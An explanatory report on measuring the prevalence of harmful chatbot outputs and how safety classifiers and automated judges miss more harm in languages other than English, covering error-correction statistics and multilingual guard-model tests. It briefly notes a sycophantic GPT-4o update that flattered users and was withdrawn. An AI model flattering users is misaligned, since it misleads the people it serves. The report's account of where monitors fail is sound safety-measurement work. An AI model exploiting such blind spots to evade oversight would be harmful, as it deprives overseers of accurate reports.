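# Undercounting harmful AI outputs in languages other than English

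## How the rate of a harmful behaviour is estimated, and where language enters

Companies that run AI chatbots try to estimate how often their models produce harmful text. They usually measure prevalence, which is the share of all outputs (or conversations, or views) in a period that are harmful under a stated policy. Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so companies rely on a safety classifier, a model that labels text harmful or harmless, and have people review a small sample. Both the classifiers and the reviewers tend to perform best in English. If they miss more harm in other languages, the estimate for all traffic may be too low.

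### Harmful outputs as incidents

In software engineering, an incident is an event that a company investigates, fixes and writes up. Most are outages. OpenAI (2026) reported that paid ChatGPT plans had elevated error rates for about 105 minutes on 10 February 2026 because demand for one of its models exceeded capacity. Such an outage is fairly easy to measure because failed requests leave errors in the logs, but a harmful reply usually doesn't, so a person or a program has to read the text to find it.

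Companies now write up some harmful behaviour in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter users, and published a postmortem that Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, compared to an outage report. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in that intergovernmental body's monitor of AI incidents, classes the harms linked to the model as an incident because people were injured or died. (The entry's text is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view.)

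Investigators need a prevalence figure to judge how many people a problem reached, whether it is growing, and whether a fix worked. The figure also helps determine an incident's severity rank, which decides how fast a company handles it and with what resources. User complaints are a poor substitute for this figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at the image-sharing site Pinterest.

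The rates being estimated are often tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe what users write, not how often ChatGPT answers badly. OpenAI warned that because such events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. It did not break the figures down by language.

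### From logs to an estimate

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It measures what people post rather than what a chatbot writes, but a chatbot developer can follow much the same steps: log the conversations, score them with a classifier, draw a sample, have people or a model label the sample, and scale the result up to all traffic. Language can cause problems at each step.

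A company cannot count harmful outputs in conversations it does not log. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off the bioweapon filters and their logging on about 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Even a complete log is of limited use for comparing languages unless each conversation is tagged with the right language. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that samples logged chats and tags them with attributes such as topic and language. Tags like these are sometimes wrong. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), researchers filtered chat logs for English and then found by hand that some conversations in other languages remained. Tagging is harder when users code-switch, which means mixing two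 languages in one message or writing one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters.

Next, a classifier gives each item a score. A guard model is a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A classifier labels an item harmful if the item's score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and a threat scores 0.3 in English but 0.06 in Swahili, the classifier labels the English version harmful and the Swahili version harmless.

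Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that it flags. If a set of replies contains 200 harmful ones and the classifier flags 150 of them, its recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it also flags 40 of 8,000 harmless replies, its false positive rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises both. Human reviewers also have a recall and a false positive rate.

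Classifiers can miss much of the harmful text even in well-studied data. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, over about a million logged ChatGPT conversations. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked turns that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool alone missed many toxic turns. They did not split these results by language.

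Classifiers learn from example text, so researchers worry most about low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing AI systems, however many people speak them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) names Swahili and Telugu as under-resourced, and each has tens of millions of speakers. A classifier is more likely to miss harmful output in a language with little text, and the missed harm could reach more people if the language is widely spoken.

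Some classifiers do not support some languages at all. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly, and used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.1 to measure toxicity. The toxicity rates cover only 72.9% of the conversations, because the rest were in languages that Detoxify does not support. Languages other than English and Japanese make up only about 20% of the collection, so the excluded 27.1% must include some conversations in Japanese, the second most common language.

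### Sampling, labelling and scaling up

When harm is rare, a simple random sample may contain almost none of it. Pinterest therefore samples more heavily from posts that its classifiers consider risky. Each post gets a weight

*w = C × (s + ε)*

where *C* is the number of views, *s* is the risk score and *ε* is a small constant that keeps every post in the running. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to *w*. When Pinterest works out the prevalence, it divides each sampled post's contribution by the probability of drawing it, which undoes the uneven sampling.

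If the classifier gave Burmese posts a tenth of the score it gives equivalent English ones, Pinterest would sample the Burmese posts roughly a tenth as often and count each one roughly ten times as heavily. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary more because it rested on fewer Burmese posts. Dobi and colleagues likewise expect drift in the risk scores to widen the confidence intervals rather than bias the estimate.

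A company that reads only what its classifier flags will miss any harmful outputs the classifier fails to flag. When Anthropic reviewed the contractor chats, a Claude model screened every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts. This is a sensible way to look for serious misuse, but the count would have left out any harmful transcript that the model didn't flag.

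A person or an automated judge then decides which sampled items are harmful. An automated judge is a language model that decides whether another model's response is acceptable. Pinterest uses a language model with written policy instructions, and before launch it checks the results against majority votes of human reviewers. Such checks often cover only English. Yan and colleagues drew 100 conversations to test their automated measure of whether chatbots had met users' requests, but evaluated only the 64 in English. They tested their topic classifier on 100 English messages. Neither test concerned harm, but both show how easily a multilingual dataset ends up with an English-only check.

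Even a reviewer who reads the language may lack guidance, because policy examples written for one culture can miss insults from another. Yong and colleagues cite "banana", which people in South-East Asia use as a slur for someone of Asian descent who has supposedly given up their own culture for a Western one. Without local examples in the policy, a reviewer would probably let it through. They also mention a vulgar Chinese word that can either insult someone or praise their talent. A reviewer relying on a dictionary would mark the praise as harmful.

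Developers can look for classifier errors by comparing two automated measures. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations for concern on a scale of 1 to 5, grouped similar conversations, and compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found harmless Dungeons & Dragons statistics that the classifiers had flagged, and translations of sexually explicit text that the classifiers had often missed. But the method treats the model's rating as correct, so if the model and the classifier both misread a language, the two measures will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

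The last step is to scale the sample up to all traffic. Pinterest can break its estimate down by segments such as the viewer's country, and a company could do the same for language, but a random sample may contain too few replies in less-used languages. If a language has 0.5% of the traffic, a random sample of 10,000 replies will contain about 50 in that language. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, there is about a 95% chance that none of the 50 is. A stratified sample avoids this problem by drawing separately from each language, so that even those with little traffic have enough replies to measure.

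Researchers sometimes exclude languages other than English from the start. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail in real use, starts with the 478,498 English transcripts among WildChat's 1,039,785. That is reasonable for a study of English, but applying its failure rates to the other 54% of transcripts would be a problem.

### How much chatbot traffic is not in English

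Public figures on this differ widely, mainly because they count different things and cover different people. OpenAI publishes data on individual ChatGPT accounts. *State of AI* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' AI models, and counts tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a count for a newer and larger release of WildChat.

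| Source | What it counts | Period | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Turns in WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | 53% |
| *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* | Conversations new to the larger WildChat, without toxic chats and duplicates | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini | 48% |
| Yan and colleagues | Publicly shared conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | 62% |
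| *State of AI* | Tokens on OpenRouter | Up to late 2025 | 83% |
| OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) | Adult users of individual ChatGPT plans, by main language | June 2026 | Under 50% |

None of these is a random sample of all chatbot use. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and over a quarter of the conversations came from Russia and China. Yan and colleagues could collect only chats that people had chosen to share. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, which *State of AI* gives as one reason for the high English share. OpenAI's figure counts people, not messages, so someone who writes mostly in Spanish and sometimes in English counts as a Spanish user. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its data leave out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and so probably underrepresent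 business and technical use.

About half of a consumer chatbot's use is probably not in English. Much of that half is in languages with plenty of text, and OpenAI lists Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as the leading ones on ChatGPT. But the languages whose share of users grew fastest between July 2023 and June 2026 were Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, each with at least a million active users. Failing to detect harmful outputs in one of these languages might barely change the worldwide estimate but still affect many people.

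### What safety researchers study

English makes up a much larger share of AI safety research than of AI traffic. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They annotated nearly 300 papers by hand and discarded 28% as off-topic. Papers on English alone rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that covered any other language rose from 1 to 35.

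The growing gap the review is known for is in absolute numbers. The ratio fell from 6 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, though the first figure doesn't mean much because it is based on seven papers from 2020. The search would also have missed papers on toxicity or hate speech whose abstracts never use the word "safe" or "safety". The imbalance is still large. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered around 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers didn't state which language they were studying.

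Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 leading models that came with a system report. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

### Three separate claims

People who write about this problem often run three claims together:

- Models produce more harm in some languages than in English.
- Classifiers miss a larger share of the harm in those languages.
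- Published estimates of prevalence are therefore too low.

Finding out whether a model is more harmful in Telugu than in English takes different evidence from finding out whether a classifier misses more harmful text in Telugu. For the first, researchers can give the model the same requests in both languages, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. For the second, they need Telugu texts with trustworthy labels, preferably from a native-authored test, which is one written by speakers of the language and not translated from English. A model could be equally safe in both languages while the classifier was much worse in one, or the classifier could be equally accurate in both while the model was much less safe in one.

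Neither result proves that a published estimate is too low. If a company uses its classifier only to guide sampling, as Pinterest does, low scores in Telugu needn't bias the estimate, provided that whoever labels the sample can read Telugu. A company can also measure its labelling errors and correct for them, though a correction based on average error rates may fix the overall figure and leave the Telugu figure wrong. A poor classifier may also flag so many harmless items that the estimate is too high, especially when harm is rare.

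The most direct evidence of undercounting would come from comparing a developer's estimate for one language with a count made by fluent readers from a random sample of the same traffic. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because the logs are private. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at a developer, cite users' privacy and competitive pressure as obstacles to releasing usage data.

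## When a weaker classifier undercounts, and when it overcounts

A classifier's mistakes can push an estimate up or down, depending on how rare the harm is and whether people check what the classifier flags. Anyone can work out the direction, even if the logs are private.

### The formula

Suppose a company takes the share of conversations that its classifier flags as its estimate of prevalence. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Harmful conversations are a share *p* of the total, and the classifier flags a fraction *r* of them. Harmless ones are the remaining 1 − *p*, and it flags a fraction *f* of those. So

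*measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)*

Subtracting the true prevalence gives the error:

*measured − true = f × (1 − p) − (1 − r) × p*

The company undercounts only if the false positives, *f* × (1 − *p*), are fewer than the harmful outputs the classifier misses, (1 − *r*) × *p*. Low recall alone doesn't guarantee an undercount, because enough false positives can offset the misses.

The two errors cancel when the true prevalence is *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*), as Dobi and colleagues note in their paper on Pinterest. The company overcounts harms that are rarer than that and undercounts harms that are more common. For a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the errors cancel at a prevalence of about 1%. If recall drops to 0.5, they cancel at about 0.2%. The company would then overcount a harm with a prevalence of 0.5% in a language where recall is 0.9 and undercount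 it in one where recall is 0.5.

### An example with three groups of languages

This example assumes a million conversations in a day and uses hypothetical rates of harm and recall. Fluent reviewers read everything the classifier flags and remove all the false positives, so *f* is effectively zero.

| Languages | Conversations | True rate | Harmful | Recall | Counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
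| English | 800,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 0.9 | 720 | 0.09% |
| Other well-resourced | 150,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 0.8 | 120 | 0.08% |
| Low-resource | 50,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 0.3 | 45 | 0.09% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 1,100 | | 885 | 0.09% |

The company counts 885 of 1,100 harmful conversations, so its total is about 20% too low. That may be tolerable, but the comparison between languages is much less accurate. The low-resource group has the same measured rate as English, 0.09%, although its true rate is three times that of English. The group accounts for 5% of all conversations but almost half of the harmful ones the classifier misses (105 of 215).

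The company could also miss a worsening trend. If 50,000 conversations moved from English to low-resource languages and each group's rate of harm stayed the same, the number of harmful conversations would rise from 1,100 to 1,200. The company's count would stay at 885, because both groups have the same measured rate.

The company can try to correct the total by dividing it by the classifier's recall. If it has measured recall only in English, it divides 885 by 0.9 and gets 983. This is closer but still 117 too low, and 100 of those 117 are in low-resource languages.

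Reviewers can make the undercount worse. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful low-resource conversations that the classifier sends them, the combined recall is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the count for that group falls from 45 to 36.

Even a correct total is a poor guide to what speakers of a particular language encounter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of Twitter posts, put the prevalence of hateful posts at 0.29% when it weighted languages equally and 0.23% when it weighted them by volume. The second figure was lower because high-volume languages such as English had lower rates and dominated the average.

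### If nobody removes the false positives

Now suppose the company has no reviewers for the low-resource languages and counts every flag. If the false positive rate there is 0.5%, the classifier flags the same 45 harmful conversations plus about 249 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.59%, almost double the true rate of 0.3%, so the company overcounts even though the classifier's recall is as poor as before.

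The break-even false positive rate for this group is about 0.21%. At that rate, the classifier flags 105 harmless conversations and misses 105 harmful ones, so the company reports the correct prevalence even though 70% of the flagged conversations are harmless. Errors can also cancel between languages. If the false positive rate is 0.5% in the low-resource group and there are human checks everywhere else, the company counts 1,134 harmful conversations in total, 3% above the true number.

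English has a much lower break-even point in this example, about 0.01%, because the classifier's recall is high in English and harmful outputs are rarer. So a company could easily overcount in English too without human checks.

Pinterest pays close attention to false positives for this reason. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% will report nearly double the true figure. Low recall can at worst reduce the estimate to zero, whereas false positives can raise it to many times the true figure when the harm is rare. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. It also has staff check sudden rises in prevalence before trusting them. Most of its false positives are borderline posts that nearly break the policy, so the inflated figure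 still reflects content users might dislike.

A company that checks only false positives, though, can badly misjudge how well its classifier handles a language. A classifier that rarely flags anything in Amharic will have an excellent false positive rate there. Sabadin (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if the developer reports only false positives.

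### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease, and gave a correction. It comes from solving the formula above for *p*:

*p = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)*

The numerator subtracts the false positives, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to account for the misses. In the low-resource group without reviewers, the measured rate is 0.5885% before rounding. Subtracting 0.5% leaves 0.0885%, and dividing by 0.295 gives the true rate of 0.3%.

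The correction works only if *r* differs from *f*. A classifier that flags 5% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones will flag 5% of all conversations whatever the true prevalence, so its output can't be used to estimate prevalence. Statisticians call the difference *r* − *f* Youden's *J*. The closer *J* is to zero, the more the correction magnifies any error in the other numbers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied the correction to automated judges. The correction works even when the true prevalence changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the true rate in tests and found almost no bias. So if the only difference between Hindi and English speakers were that Hindi speakers asked for harmful material more often, and the classifier were equally accurate in both languages, a company could correct both counts with a single pair of error rates.

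### One correction for several languages

Even if the classifier reads some languages worse than others, a single pair of error rates can give the right total. In work on disease surveys, Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that average error rates introduce little bias if researchers measure them on a simple random sample of the population they are studying. In the example with reviewers, the average recall over all harmful conversations is 885/1,100, or about 0.80. Dividing 885 by that recall gives the correct total of 1,100.

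Applying the same 0.80 to each group gives 895 harmful conversations in English, when the true number is 800, and 56 in the low-resource languages, when the true number is 150. The total also becomes wrong when the mix of languages changes. After the shift of 50,000 conversations described above, the old average would again give 1,100, but the true number is 1,200.

The remedy is to correct each language separately. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the error rates within each group, correcting each group's result, and then averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. In the example, the separate corrections give 800, 150 and 150. This method requires labelling enough text in every language to measure its error rates.

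Correcting a estimate with another group's error rates can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used an automated judge to compare how accurately Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but a company that corrected its Telugu figures with English error rates could have the same problem.

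New model versions can cause a similar problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that correcting a new version's results with error rates measured on the old one magnifies any difference in the judge's accuracy between the two. A company may therefore have to measure the judge's error rates again in each language when it updates its chatbot.

Wrong assumptions also cause larger errors when the classifier is weak. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated what happens when researchers measure a classifier's errors on one dataset and use them to estimate prevalence in another. One method assumes, as Rogan–Gladen does, that harmful items get the same spread of scores in both datasets, and that harmless items do too. In a simulation where this was false, the estimate was 63% with a strong classifier, when the true prevalence was 60%, and 98% with a weak one, when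 the true prevalence was 33%.

The alternative method assumes that an item with a given score is equally likely to be harmful in both datasets. It wouldn't fix a comparison between English and Swahili if the classifier gives Swahili threats lower scores than similar English threats. A Swahili message scoring 0.06 would then be more likely to be harmful than an English message with the same score.

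Pinterest measures its labeller's error rates on random subsamples of the posts it draws each day, and weights them by views. Dobi and colleagues recommend this over a convenient test set because the labeller may do worse on risky or popular posts. This method should give a sound average for the whole site, but that average can't show whether recall is much lower in Burmese.

### Why the correction struggles with rare harm

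When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can greatly change the corrected prevalence, because the company has to subtract one small number from another. In the low-resource group without reviewers, the measured rate is about 0.59% and the false positive rate is 0.5%. If the company mistakenly used a false positive rate of 0.4%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.64%, more than twice the true prevalence. If it used 0.6%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero.

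In an East African survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.7%. But the false positive rate came from a study with only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

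Corrected rates do sometimes come out negative in practice. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, studied how many people had antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. In one North Carolina study, fewer people tested positive than the test's false positive rate predicted, so the corrected prevalence was negative, and they set it to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of chatbots that recommend products missing from a catalogue, measured one of its error rates for films from only three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected figures were negative. A safety team that set a negative figure to zero for a low-resource language might easily mistake a lack of data for a lack of harmful outputs.

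Pinterest leaves the correction off by default. Staff monitor the labeller's recall and false positive rate, and report the uncorrected prevalence. They switch the correction on when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's and people's labels is nearly as large as the smallest change they want to detect. Dobi and colleagues explain that for rare harms, most of the uncertainty in a corrected figure comes from the false positive rate, so Pinterest mostly checks harmless posts.

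This rule is reasonable for a whole site but much harder to apply in one small language. If the measured prevalence is 0.1%, a tenth of it is 0.01%, and a company would need about 30,000 harmless replies with no false positives to be confident that the false positive rate was below that. The rule also doesn't separately address low recall. If the classifier has few false positives but a recall of 0.3 in one language, it might never trigger the first condition there, and its misses might be too few to trigger the second for the site as a whole.

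### Reviewing only high scores, or sampling by score

If reviewers read only the conversations that score above a threshold, they will see 45 of the 150 harmful ones in the low-resource group. Hiring more or better reviewers wouldn't uncover the other 105, and the company couldn't tell from the reviewed conversations that recall was 0.3.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of English chatbot logs, had this problem. It mainly checked turns that its detectors had flagged, which showed how often a flag was right but not how many cases the detectors missed. When people read 29 unflagged turns, they found 4 missed cases (13.8%), but with so few turns the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 30.6%. A check this small is nearly useless for rarer harms. In the example, the 105 missed conversations are among almost 50,000 unflagged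 ones, so a reviewer who read 29 at random would have a 94% chance of finding none.

A large random sample of unflagged items solves the problem. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for mentions of pregnant people in 5,018,079 police reports of car crashes in Texas. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports. An AI model read all of those and confirmed 5,333, then read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate what the search had missed. People checked a sample of the model's answers and found almost no errors. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, about 0.11% of the reports, as rare as the harm in the example. The Rogan–Gladen correction worked well because the model's false positive rate was close to zero, which a company can't count on in a language its models read poorly.

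Pinterest's weighted sampling is much safer than reviewing only high scores, but it can still mislead people who look at one day at a time.

To see why, suppose the company draws about 10,000 of its million conversations each day, each with a chance proportional to its score, and the average score is 0.02. Fluent readers label every conversation drawn. The 45 harmful low-resource conversations the classifier detects each score 0.5, so each has a 25% chance of selection and counts as 4 when drawn. The 105 it misses each score 0.01, so each has a 0.5% chance of selection and counts as 200 when drawn.

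On about 59% of days the company will draw none of the 105, and the measured rate for the group will be about 0.09%, the same as if reviewers had seen only the high scores. On about 31% of days it will draw one, and the measured rate will be about 0.49%. On the remaining days it will draw two or more, and the rate will be higher still. The measured rate averages 0.3% over many days, which is correct, but on most days it is far too low.

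This is a general property of such weighted estimates. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that in small samples most of these estimates fall below their own average, and that larger samples reduce the problem. Pooling days helps because it enlarges the sample. In the example, the chance of drawing none of the 105 in a week is under 3%. Pinterest smooths its figures over seven days before it sends alerts.

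In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. The average estimate moved by less than 0.3% of its value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. They also found that relying too heavily on the scores causes a handful of posts with very large weights to dominate the estimate. These tests degraded the scores for all posts together, so they don't show how much precision a single badly scored language would lose.

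Pinterest's checks on sudden rises could also lead it to overlook real harm. The system identifies days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the estimate, and when a rise triggers an alert, experts review the most influential posts. This review is sensible because many rises come from labelling errors, but in the example, the company sees the harm its classifier misses only on days with a sudden rise. If the experts can't read the language well, they may dismiss a real case as a false positive.

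Pinterest gives posts that have no score a substitute, such as the day's median score. If a classifier doesn't work in a language, a substitute may be better than a real score that is wrongly close to zero. A company could also set a higher minimum chance of selecting text in such languages for labelling, though it would then label more harmless text.

### A judge that caught about one problem in five

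Sampling works only if whoever labels the sample recognises the harm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how much an automated judge missed in a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested the version set up for a Singapore coffee brand whose customers use English, Mandarin or a mix of the two. People read full transcripts and recorded the problems, such as items that the agent wrongly treated as being in the customer's basket.

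In one batch, the automated check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed every conversation, although people had confirmed 23 separate defects. Pooling its batches, the team estimated recall at roughly 18%.

They then used the Rogan–Gladen correction to show how much a check with such a recall could undercount. If a check with a recall of about 0.2 reported problems in 10% of conversations, the true figure would be between 29% and 56%, about three to six times as high, depending on the false positive rate.

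Zhang and colleagues rightly call this an order-of-magnitude illustration. They did not measure the false positive rate. Their recall is the share of recurring *types* of problem that the check caught, but the correction needs the share of individual cases. They also generated the test conversations to include many of the situations that the check handles worst, so they expect the undercount to be smaller with real customers.

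The misses came mainly from the design of the check, not from the language. The judge's notes often described the problems, but its scoring form had no suitable category for them, and the final pass-or-fail check didn't use its scores. The defects were also mostly botched orders, not harmful text. The study shows that a deployed check can miss most of what it is supposed to find, but it isn't evidence that checks miss more in Mandarin than in English.

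The batch with no failures also shows a limit of the correction. If the measured rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero reading can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is slightly too strong if the company knows the recall. With a recall of 0.2, finding nothing in 10,000 randomly chosen replies would suggest a true rate below about 0.15%. But if nobody has measured recall in a language, it could be close to zero, and a report of no harmful replies would then be compatible with almost any true rate.

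## Tests of safety classifiers in different languages

Researchers measure how much harmful text a classifier misses by giving it texts with known labels. Running the same test in several languages shows whether recall is lower outside English. Most of the tests below use open classifiers, which anyone can download and run.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and two co-authors tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Two of the guard models are versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. The third guard model, PolyGuard, has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

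The texts come from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate-speech classifiers, and its multilingual version, which covers ten more languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the texts. For each language, the researchers used about 140 examples of implicit hate, statements that demean a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. They also used about 900 harmless texts that look like hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The guard models were slow, so in most languages they labelled only about 420 of the harmless texts.

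The table gives the guard models' error rates in six of the languages. The Hindi texts are romanised, which means written in Latin letters.

| Language | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 19.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
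| Polish | 42.1% | 18.6% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 27.9% | 24.3% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

All three guard models missed hate most often in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The differences are too large to be explained by chance. Even with Hindi excluded, Qwen3Guard 8B's miss rate was 55 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English, whereas the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst languages.

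If a company used Qwen3Guard 8B to count this kind of hate in Arabic, had reviewers remove the false positives, and then adjusted the count using the model's English recall, its estimate would be about 40% of the true number.

PolyGuard missed less hate partly because it flagged so many texts. In every language, it labelled more than half of the harmless texts as harmful. This false-alarm rate was highest in Arabic, where PolyGuard also missed more hate than in any other language except Hindi.

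Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false positive rate, accounts for both missed harmful texts and false alarms. For Qwen3Guard 8B it is 0.65 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.03 in romanised Hindi. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by *J*, so it would multiply an error in the measured rate by about 1.5 in English, 13 in Arabic and 33 in romanised Hindi. *J* should be higher on ordinary traffic, where few harmless texts resemble hate as closely as those in the test do.

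Individual native speakers who had labelled the texts for the test suites did much better than the systems at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. The researchers scored each system by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each person, they used the average of the person's accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless texts, which is comparable to AUC. The native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, and no system scored above 0.64 in either.

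The five systems were tested in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless texts as hateful.

### Larger models helped in nine languages

In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

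Qwen3Guard 8B even missed more hate in those two languages than the small version did. It flagged less text overall, which was an improvement in English because it was much better than the small version at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. In Arabic it was hardly any better at this, so it mostly just missed more hate. A developer who switched to the larger model and checked only the average would see an improvement and might not notice that recall in Arabic had fallen.

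PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so a developer can't assume that a classifier works well in every language it officially supports. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful texts in romanised Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

The study is limited to hate speech, mostly the subtle kind. The texts are short and built from templates, with only about 20 for implicit hate in each language. The texts in different languages aren't translations of each other, so the Arabic ones may simply be harder. Developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots under a broad policy, not to moderate hate speech, and PolyGuard had to judge each text as a request with no reply.

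All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems. Some of its systems are designed to detect harmful behaviour rather than harmful words, which is the approach the paper recommends. The authors didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they released the tested systems' outputs for every text so that others can check the results.

### African languages

None of those eleven languages is low-resource. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu.

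The test started with English questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a set of rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and the conversations, and the models under test had to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules.

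The results are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. A perfect score is 100.

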